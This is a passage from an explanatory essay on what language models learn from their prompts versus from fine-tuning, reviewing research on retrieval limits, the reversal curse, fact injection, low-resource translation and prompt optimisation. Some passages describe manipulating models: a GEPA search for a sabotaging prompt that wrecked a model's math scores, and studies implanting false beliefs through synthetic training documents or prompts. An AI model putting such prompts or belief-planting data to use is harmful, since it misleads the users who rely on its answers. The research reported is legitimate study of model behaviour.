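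Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer can carry out one such step. They average over the examples instead of adding, which only rescales the step size. Their proof leaves out softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one. They then trained a single layer on random problems of this type. After a correction for scale, its weights matched those they had constructed by hand. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it. When they restored softmax, the match was looser.

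It is less clear which algorithm larger transformers use. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can perform gradient descent or an exact regression method, but notes that its bounds cover what it takes to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each one. The trained 16-layer model in that paper agreed best with least squares, which calculates the best line directly and would answer 6 at once. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a method that also takes account of the curvature of the error. In the example, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, so the step is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 and the prediction again reaches 6 immediately. Under either account, small transformers fit a model to the examples in their prompt.

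A commercial language model may not do the same with a prompt full of invoices. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In their construction for more complicated problems, earlier parts of the network turn the raw input into features, and gradient descent then refits only a linear rule on top of them. A few examples could therefore teach the assistant how much weight this firm gives to a late delivery, if training had already given it a feature for late deliveries. This mechanism can't build a missing feature, although other mechanisms might.

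### A prompt for every program

Beyond the narrow problem of fitting lines, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. A computable function is anything that some computer program can work out. They designed a very simple programming language with instructions to move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, and jump to another instruction depending on the digit underneath. The prompt is a program in this language, and the transformer carries it out step by step, writing its progress down as text. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t written steps.

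The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room for written steps, and "hardmax" attention, which uses only the best match. More importantly, Qiu and colleagues constructed the weights instead of training them, so the result does not show whether training ever produces such a transformer. The prompt also has to contain the whole program. For any computable way of judging a disputed invoice, the theorem guarantees that a prompt exists, but it gives no help in writing one if nobody at the firm can spell out the method.

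Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study a problem closer to the firm's, where the weights are fixed and only the text can vary. They prove that deciding whether a good prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so a fast procedure that always finds a good prompt is very unlikely to exist. The result concerns the worst case, and people still find useful prompts every day.

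Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers accurately through prompts of reasonable length. This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' result, but Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the special construction of the earlier transformer. The kind of attention probably matters too. Softmax gives every token some attention, so the question counts for less as the prompt grows, while hardmax does not dilute it in this way.

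Dilution is the sharpest contrast with learning in weights. More training data generally makes a model better, but once a prompt is long enough relative to the answer, any given transformer treats two questions almost identically if they have the same length and end in the same token. A very short prompt has the opposite weakness, because its influence fades over a long answer. At least some transformers avoid both problems when the prompt's length grows in proportion to the answer's. The theorem doesn't give the length at which dilution sets in for a particular model, so the firm can't use it to judge whether a window of one million tokens is too long.

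Another of their results guarantees that a prompt tuned on examples will perform similarly on new cases, but only if there are many examples relative to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 945,000 examples to keep the gap between performance on the examples and on new cases within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is so large because the guarantee must cover any prompt an automatic search could find, including one that simply encodes the answers. A guide that an experienced clerk writes from understanding may work with far fewer checks, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that.

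### What a prompt cannot change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares prompts with changes to the weights. The comparison includes prefix-tuning, in which developers put a short series of trained vectors in front of the input and leave the model's weights unchanged. These vectors need not correspond to words, so a prefix can do more than text can. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks full prefixes as more expressive than trained input vectors, and trained input vectors as more expressive than text prompts. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to notes and instructions.

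The limit comes from the way attention divides its shares. Suppose a token attends to two words, A and B, with scores of 3 and 1, so that they get 75% and 25% of its attention. A prefix P with a score of 4 takes half the total:

output = (3A + 1B + 4P) ÷ 8

A and B now get 37.5% and 12.5%. The prefix has reduced the attention to both and added content of its own, but the ratio between them is still three to one. No prefix can make this layer attend more to B than to A, even if the task requires it, because the scores for A and B depend on the weights. Petrov and colleagues conclude that these methods are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable values, and that they can't learn tasks that need new attention patterns.

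That argument is exact only within one layer. In a deep network, the prefix changes the first layer's output, and the next layer computes its attention scores from that output, so its attention can change too. Even so, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no trained prompt can make a fixed transformer fit some small datasets, first for a single layer and then for several. It is not known how often real office work resembles these hard cases. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes do best with little data, when they steer the model towards a mixture of tasks it already learned in pretraining. Such steering may be all the assistant needs to handle disputes at a fairly typical firm.

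*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a clearer example of how pretraining limits what a model can learn from its input. A model is pretrained to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the best forecast for another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The model is then tested on two equally common kinds of coin, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. After 12 heads in 20 flips, the odds are 256 to 1 that the coin is the 80% kind, so the forecast should be about 0.80, but the pretrained rule gives 13/22, or 0.59.

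Putting extra flips in the prompt doesn't solve this. With *a* extra heads and *b* extra tails, the forecast becomes (13 + a)/(22 + a + b). The same prompt must also bring the forecast down to 0.20 after 8 heads in 20 flips. But the two forecasts can differ by at most 4/22, or 0.18, and the task needs a difference of 0.60. In the paper's experiments, trained vectors consistently improved the model's predictions but could not make the adaptation optimal. Fine-tuning can change the rule the model uses to update on each flip. An assistant might likewise read a hundred of the firm's cases and still weigh the evidence as it was trained to.

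### What a search by vectors cannot return

External memory adds a limit of its own, because the assistant can only use the passages that its search returns. The lists of numbers that most systems match, one for each passage and one for the question, are called embeddings. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, count how many different results such a search can produce. Suppose a store has n passages, and every set of k passages must be the clear winner for some question, ahead of the rest by a score gap of 2γ. Then the length d of the embeddings must satisfy:

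C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own question vector, and a space of d dimensions can hold only a limited number of vectors that are far enough apart. With γ = 0.1, a store of a million passages needs at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair, 52 to retrieve every set of ten and 3,296 to retrieve every set of a thousand. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096.

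This bound is generous for an accounts department, which rarely needs a thousand documents at once. The researchers also optimised the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent language, and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough to retrieve any pair from about four million documents. Real embedding models do far worse. Weller and colleagues tested them on 50,000 short profiles of what people like, using questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct people. The models struggled to get even 20% of the correct people into their top 100 results. With only 46 profiles, none solved the task even when it could return 20 of them. Training an embedding model on similar questions barely helped.

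Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. A keyword search came close to a perfect score on the full set, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms. So the failure comes from compressing each passage into a single vector. A firm can avoid much of it by combining search methods or, if the store is small, by letting the model read everything. The theorem covers only single-vector search and sets no limit on a system that is allowed to miss a few passages. It also can't predict which combinations of documents will fail, so the firm may not find out that its search never returns the order, the delivery record and the note of a telephone call together until a dispute depends on all three.

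## Experiments on facts: the same material in the prompt and in the weights

When the assistant's search finds the right passage, the firm can put it in the model's prompt or train the model on it, and several groups of researchers have compared the two methods. They typically invent a fact, so that it can't already be in any model's training data, and use two copies of the same model. One copy is given the fact in its prompt, while the other is trained on the fact and then answers questions without it in the prompt.

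In the accounts department, the fact might be that Corvane is the parent company of Pellam Freight, a customer. Another line of the same file gives Corvane's subsidiaries 60 days to pay. Nobody has run the experiment on these two sentences, but results with similar ones suggest what a model would answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Question | Both sentences in the prompt | Both sentences trained into the weights |
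|---|---|---|
| What is Pellam Freight's parent company? | Corvane | Corvane |
| Which customer has Corvane as its parent company? | Pellam Freight | Usually a wrong name |
| How long does Pellam Freight have to pay? | 60 days | Usually a wrong number |

### The reversal curse

The wrong name in the second row is an example of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) using facts about invented celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order. When they then gave the model a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, the correct name was no more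 probable than a random one. A larger dataset, other model sizes and extra examples in both orders made no difference. However, GPT-4 could easily reverse such a sentence when it was in the prompt.

Much of this comes from how models are trained. Training raises the probability of each word given the words before it, so "Pellam Freight's parent company is Corvane" makes "Corvane" more likely after "Pellam Freight", but it doesn't make "Pellam Freight" more likely after "Corvane". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training on the forward direction leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero. A model that reads the sentence in its prompt has access to both names and can go from either one to the other.

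The reversal curse probably affects ordinary training too. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

An early remedy for the reversal curse was to train on each text in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but the names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked inside models trained with remedies of this general kind. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, with little sign of a single fact they could use in either direction.

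### What a model can infer from the same text

Berglund and colleagues mentioned the success in context only briefly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one condition they put the whole training set in the prompt, and in the other they fine-tuned the model on it.

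On the invented celebrities, the model had to choose among four names, so guessing would score about 25%. With the facts in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it had not learned the reversed facts and always preferred the names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description.

The gap was smaller when the facts were nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model was asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Nonsense words may have made the long prompt harder to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense, the in-context score also fell considerably.

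They also tested syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning, the model scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because a few forms of syllogism follow familiar patterns of words. It did much better when the statements were in the prompt.

The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model got only one article in eight in its prompt, because long contexts interfered with its answers, while the fine-tuned copy trained on all of them. In-context learning still did moderately better overall. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals in this test, because other facts supported the same conclusions. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can also use that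 fact to infer that eagles are birds. On the hardest questions, about categories for which the articles gave only one fact, in-context learning was barely better than fine-tuning.

To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues then had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also put the entire training set in its prompt and had it write out what followed from each document. They added all of this text to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrity test as the model that had the facts in its prompt, and it did better on many of the other tests.

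The inferences were implicit in the original data, but the model did not learn them in training. At the firm, a model with the customer file in its prompt could write "Corvane's subsidiaries include Pellam Freight" and "Pellam Freight has 60 days to pay", and the firm could then train on both sentences. The method works only for inferences that a person or model writes out beforehand.

These results come from one family of models, and they depend on the model being good at using material in its prompt. On a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, putting the material in the prompt did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

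### Reading the news and training on it

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) uses material closer to office work than facts about femp and glon. It contains 75 plausible news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions on the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 7 × 4 = 28. In another, a programming library now accepts a second name for one of its settings, and the question is what code that uses the new name will print.

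The tests used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. With the news in the prompt, the models with at least 3 billion weights mostly answered correctly, but the two smallest often failed. After plain fine-tuning, models of every size did poorly.

The plain fine-tuning was rather weak, however. The model trained on short conversations in which a user asks for news on a topic and the model recites the item, so it never practised applying the definition of addiplication to numbers. In a stronger version, the model wrote questions about each item, answered them with the item in its prompt, and then trained on those questions and answers without the item. With about a thousand of these conversations per item, the larger models came close to their in-context scores in mathematics and programming, but they improved less in the other three areas. Poor training material therefore caused much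 of the original gap, though apparently not all of it.

The experiments also showed two ways in which reading and training interfere with each other. First, when a training conversation began with the news item itself, the model learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. Park and colleagues suggest that the item made the answers easy to predict, so training had little to correct. A firm's handbook that defines a term on page 2 and applies it on page 30 could be poor training material for the same reason. Second, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse at answering questions with the news in its prompt, although longer training often restored this ability.

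### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it when the prompt's format differs from the training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model of about 410 million weights on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", where X and Y were invented. The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the answer after "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training on the same sentences did not change this.

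Another copy of the model had first trained on different facts in five phrasings, including questions and commands. It then trained on the same new sentences as the first copy and answered the "- Capital of X:" form correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither stage had used that form. When the earlier training covered currencies instead of capitals, the figure was 90%. The second copy had already learned how to retrieve facts. Commercial models are originally trained on a huge variety of phrasings, which may be why GPT-3 could answer new questions about the celebrities as long as the order was right. This failure is therefore probably much milder in the models that firms use.

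Combining two facts is harder. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on real biomedical and academic facts that the models hardly knew. One fact was that the protein IGFBP3 is found in embryos, and another was that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts, but they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required two of them, such as which drug targets a protein found in embryos.

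The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the starting item (here, the embryo) from one layer to another. This adds no new information, yet accuracy rose to between 18% and 54% with the best choice of layers. Those figures are upper bounds, since the researchers found the best layers by checking against the right answers. They concluded that training often stores a fact in layers where the rest of the reasoning cannot use it. Changing the training so that the useful layers also held the fact nearly doubled accuracy on one model.

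The payment question about Pellam Freight has this form. A model answering from its weights in one pass has to recall "Corvane" early enough for later layers to look up Corvane's terms. If it can write "Pellam Freight's parent company is Corvane" first, it can read the name from its context while recalling the terms.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to reward long written reasoning that recalled relevant facts and led to correct answers. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had never practised reasoning. Adding written-out inferences to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, gave no benefit on that second set.

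Pure reversals stayed well below the in-context score, and one of the model's successful attempts shows why. Asked who had broken records as a free-diver and swum with the Kraken, the model recalled one invented celebrity after another (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) and checked each against the description. It could do this because it had learned to get from names to descriptions, but it had to recall the right name first. This works with the 120 names in the experiment but would work poorly on a list of 50,000 customers.

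This agrees with a broader suggestion in *Latent learning* (2025), which compares models with what is known about animal memory. A stored episode brought back into context can be used for purposes that nobody had in mind at the time, while learning in weights may stay closer to the task and format of the original experience.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

In most of these comparisons, the model that reads always has the right text, but a working system has to find it first. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, included the search. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 that required combining several pieces of information, and put them to three models of about 7 billion weights trained before that year. The results for one of them, Llama 2, are typical:

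| Method | Correct answers (guessing scores 25%) |
|---|---|
| No new information | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the text of the articles | 32.9% |
| Retrieval from the same articles | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 83.2% |

Retrieval beat training on the raw text by a wide margin, as the other experiments suggest it would. Training on questions and answers beat retrieval, but the comparison was not quite even. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. The fine-tuned model had also practised choosing among four machine-written options, which may have taught it what correct options look like, while the model that used retrieval got only three examples in its prompt. Still, the result suggests that a firm that can predict the questions it will face, and is willing to generate thousands of them, may do better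 with training than with retrieval.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a large number of synthetic documents generated from a small collection of texts. This raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% when answering without access to the texts. The gain was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, in a setting where the search almost always found the right passage. Combining the two methods did better than retrieval alone.

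Other work also finds the two complementary. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that putting documents into the weights helps a model reason over several steps and ignore irrelevant passages, but loses a lot of the detail in the text. The accounts assistant could easily lose the exact credit limit this way.

*Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that an adapter trained on up to 99 documents beat a keyword search over them. This is weak evidence against retrieval because, as the paper warns, each result comes from a single training run and the score favours a certain style of answer.

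Training new facts into a model can also damage it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier work in which such training was slow and made models more likely to state falsehoods. *DKL* (2026) adds that continued training on documents harms a model's ability to follow instructions. Its remedy is to train the base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and then merge the resulting weights with those of the finished assistant.

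### Facts that affect answers without a search

The case for storing a fact in the weights is stronger when nobody asks about the fact directly. If a clerk requests a letter to Pellam Freight about a late payment, a search for the customer's name may find the invoice but miss the page about Corvane's subsidiaries. A model with Pellam Freight's ownership stored in its weights does not need to retrieve that page.

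Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied how deeply models take up facts of this kind in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In one condition they tried 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the best. In another they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. A third method, editing the particular weights thought to hold a fact, did worse than both.

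The prompted and the trained models both used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. When asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, they usually gave answers consistent with the higher temperature. So a fact can influence answers to indirect questions without being in the weights, as long as it is in the prompt every time. Slocum and colleagues did not include a system that had to search for the fact, a comparison that a firm with thousands of facts on file would need.

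When the researchers told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the false fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave up the fact, while the trained model mostly kept it. Letting a similarly trained model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. Training was less effective for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

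These results probably exaggerate the weakness of prompts for ordinary office facts. A model should abandon a claim about cakes that contradicts everything else it has learned, but nothing it has learned contradicts Corvane's owning Pellam Freight. Firmness can be a disadvantage too, because if the firm trains in a fact that turns out to be wrong, a clerk may not be able to correct the assistant in conversation. Training can also make a model overuse a fact. Without the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the trained model tended to bring up its new fact in answer to unrelated questions.

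Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effects of training from a prompt. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact at the start of each document. They then put new facts in its prompt and measured how often it acted on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. It did this 9% of the time before the training and 86% after. When challenged, the trained model still gave up such facts more readily than models trained on the particular fact. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact largely destroyed.

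The original model's low score overstates its failure. The model often went along with the fact but named the prompt as its source, and the test counted that against it. Naming the source would be useful in an accounts department, because a clerk who doubts that Corvane owns Pellam Freight could open the customer file and check.

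## Experiments on skills: languages, puzzles and task performance learned from the prompt

Context may be able to teach a model skills as well as facts. A model that reads about Corvane and Pellam Freight only has to repeat or combine what the file contains, whereas settling a disputed invoice takes skill.

Whether that is true depends on what the model could already do. Suppose the firm handles a short delivery by comparing three documents, subtracting, checking the result against a limit and writing to the customer. A good model can do each of these on request, so it may only need a page listing the steps. This is a recombined skill. A new skill includes at least one step that the model can't perform however clearly somebody describes it, like reasoning about eigenvectors for Byrnes's imagined model trained without any linear algebra. The distinction is blurry because people can often break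 a hard step into easier ones, but a rough test is to spell out the steps and see whether the model can follow them.

### A language from one grammar book

Translating Kalamang is closer to a new skill for language models than most test tasks are. The language is newly documented and almost absent from the web, so the models' training data contained very little of it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a test, Machine Translation from One Book, around a 500-page Kalamang grammar book. They put the book in a model's prompt and asked for translations between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading about it.

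The book contains grammar explanations and more than a thousand example sentences with English translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the model's translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures overlap with the correct translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

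| What the prompt contained | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences, a word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

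The explanations take up four-fifths of the book, and adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, they seemed to add 3.6 points, but only 0.7 when the examples came with a linguist's word-by-word notes. Scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. That would also explain why these sections alone beat an empty prompt, since they contain many Kalamang words.

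So the model mostly used the grammar as a phrasebook, finding words and sentences similar to the ones it needed and combining them, which it could already do in other languages.

Aycock and colleagues also compared reading with training. They fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with only 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs for an hour on a single chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, matching Gemini when it read the whole book, and 28.6 into English, about six points below Gemini. NLLB could already translate other languages, so this result doesn't show that training can teach a new skill where reading can't.

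Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower when fine-tuned on the same sentences than when given them in its prompt. Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion weights, did better with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version scored 18.5 translating into Kalamang with nothing about the language in its prompt, while the standard version scored 7.3 with the sentences in its prompt. Adding the plain sentences to the fine-tuned version's prompt lowered its score to 13.0, but adding the sentences with the linguist's notes raised it to 28.8. A model that is weak at using its prompt apparently gains more from training, though text in the prompt can still help a lot if it comes in a useful form.

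Translation may be a poor test of grammar, so Aycock and colleagues also asked Gemini to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. It labelled 45.4% of the parts correctly with the example sentences, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations alone. It did best, at 46.1%, with the examples plus a compact list of the language's features, such as its word order, which suggests that it could use a little grammar in condensed form. That score was slightly higher than those of five systems trained for this task, though some of them were better at labelling whole words.

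The book was also written for linguists, not learners, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024. The models of late 2026 reason at length before answering and might apply a rule where the older model only matched examples, so the finding that explanations don't help may no longer hold. There seem to be no published scores for these newer models.

### Many examples or better instructions

Prompting with more than a thousand sentence pairs is a form of many-shot prompting. Once context windows grew larger than GPT-3's, researchers tried putting hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the prompt. They were interested partly because the same examples could be used for fine-tuning, which made prompting a direct alternative to training.

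More examples were not always better. In the Kalamang tests, Gemini scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang with the five most similar example sentences for each word, which were picked by a search and came to about 800 words in all. With all the book's sentence pairs in the prompt, it scored 26.6.

Other researchers built programs that search for good prompts. At first, choosing good examples often worked better than improving the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, found the opposite. Their program writes only instructions, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini it gained an average of 12.2 points over six tasks, against 5.6 for a leading program that tunes instructions and examples together. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter. They attribute the change partly to newer models being better at following instructions and reviewing their own mistakes.

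GEPA works by trial and error, but with written criticism at each step. Take a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The prompt for the second search starts as a single line, which tells the model to turn the question and a summary of the first document into a query. GEPA then repeats these steps:

1. It runs the system on three training questions and records everything the model wrote, the score, and feedback in words, here a list of the relevant documents that the search missed.
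2. A language model reads this record along with the current prompt, works out what in the prompt went wrong and writes a new version.
3. If the new version does better on the same three questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to improve from those that hold the top score on at least one validation question, favouring prompts that lead on many.

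The last step keeps the search from getting stuck. When the researchers always chose the best prompt so far to improve, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

By the end, the single line had grown into a page of advice. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

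Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at each task (12 in most of these experiments) and favours those that did better than the rest of their group. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. A trial is one run of the system on one task.

| Task | Before | After GRPO (24,000 trials) | After GEPA | GEPA's trials |
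|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding the evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: obeying exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
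| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

This is an impressive result for learning in text, but it is not a clean comparison of text with weights because the two methods received different feedback. GEPA's two largest wins came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback named the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. The kind of feedback may matter more than whether the lesson is stored in text or weights.

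GRPO's training run was also short. Agrawal and colleagues write that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of trials. According to their appendix, the main runs had 500 training steps and accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each weight update, which would mean only about 25 updates. GRPO hardly changed the score on HotpotQA and IFBench, which looks more like too little training than a limit on what weights can learn. However, the researchers tried several settings by hand, and on one task they trained all the weights instead of an adapter and found a similar gap.

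GRPO won only on competition mathematics. Advice seems least likely to help there, because the task is already clear and the model can't do it reliably. However, the test had 30 problems, each answered five times, so GRPO's six-point lead amounts to nine answers out of 150. GEPA was slightly ahead on the other mathematics test.

GEPA's prompts probably supplied knowledge about the tasks rather than new abilities. The prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, from 53.0 to 62.0, not far short of the 65.2 that GPT-4.1 mini reached with prompts tuned for it. The prompts probably gave both models useful information, such as which document to look for next, since a page of text could hardly have given two unrelated models the same new ability. The same should hold for an invoice guide, as long as the model can carry out the steps.

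Prompts can also change a score greatly without teaching the model anything. As a stress test, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, and it found one with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini hadn't forgotten any mathematics, but with this prompt its score on the mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10% because it ended most answers with the blank placeholder from its instructions.

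In a small side experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted something closer to a new skill, writing programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. Even when it had ten attempts and could learn from error messages, its programs used only 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Letting it search the technical manuals raised this to 16%, and a single prompt written by GEPA raised it to 27% without the manuals. But GEPA had tuned the prompt on the same programs used in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model could write others equally well.

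GEPA also needs a stable task. In one experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), its gains largely disappeared when the subject changed.

### Unfamiliar rulebooks

GEPA needs tasks with scores. An accounts department may not have these, but is more likely to have a manual. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tested whether models can work from a manual they have never seen. It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench.

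Experts wrote 500 contexts containing rules or data that models could not have known, such as the legal system of an invented country, a new programming language or a doctored product manual. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens and come with 1,899 tasks in total. About half of the tasks depend on the answer to an earlier task. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the new material was necessary.

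In one task, the context is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a nonexistent function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its plan left out the required request for airspace and didn't fill in which drone would fly where. It met two of the four requirements, which counts as a failure.

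In February 2026 the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The scores are low partly because a task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses one scores nothing. If a model met each requirement independently 92% of the time, it would solve 0.92^16.6, or about 25%, of the tasks. The researchers had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an expert clerk with an unfamiliar manual and only one attempt would do much better than the models or only somewhat better.

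The errors suggest carelessness more than inability. Over half of the failed answers ignored something in the context, about a third or more broke the required format, and over 60% misapplied what the model had read, with many answers making several of these errors. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it checked back to the task or the context, usually to an explicit statement. It also found that twelve methods for helping models use a context improved little on putting the whole text in the prompt.

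Models did worse when they had to use judgment as well as apply a rule. On tasks that involved finding and applying the provisions of a regulation, every model solved more than 29%. Tasks that asked for legal advice, where the model had to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion, were much harder, and one model's score was over 25 points lower. The accounts assistant does both kinds of work, so it should apply a rule about short deliveries reasonably well but be worse at deciding whether a customer's excuse is credible.

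The benchmark can't show whether training would teach that judgement better, because Dou and colleagues did not train any model on the manuals, though they recommend context as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning. They also write that only the knowledge in their tests is new and that the model supplies the reasoning itself, so by their account CL-bench tests recombined skills.

Later scores are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 scored highest of twelve models, at 22.2%, on CL-bench Life, a companion test built from messy everyday material, according to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*. GPT-5.5 predates the GPT-6 models, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do with a rulebook.

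### Games without instructions

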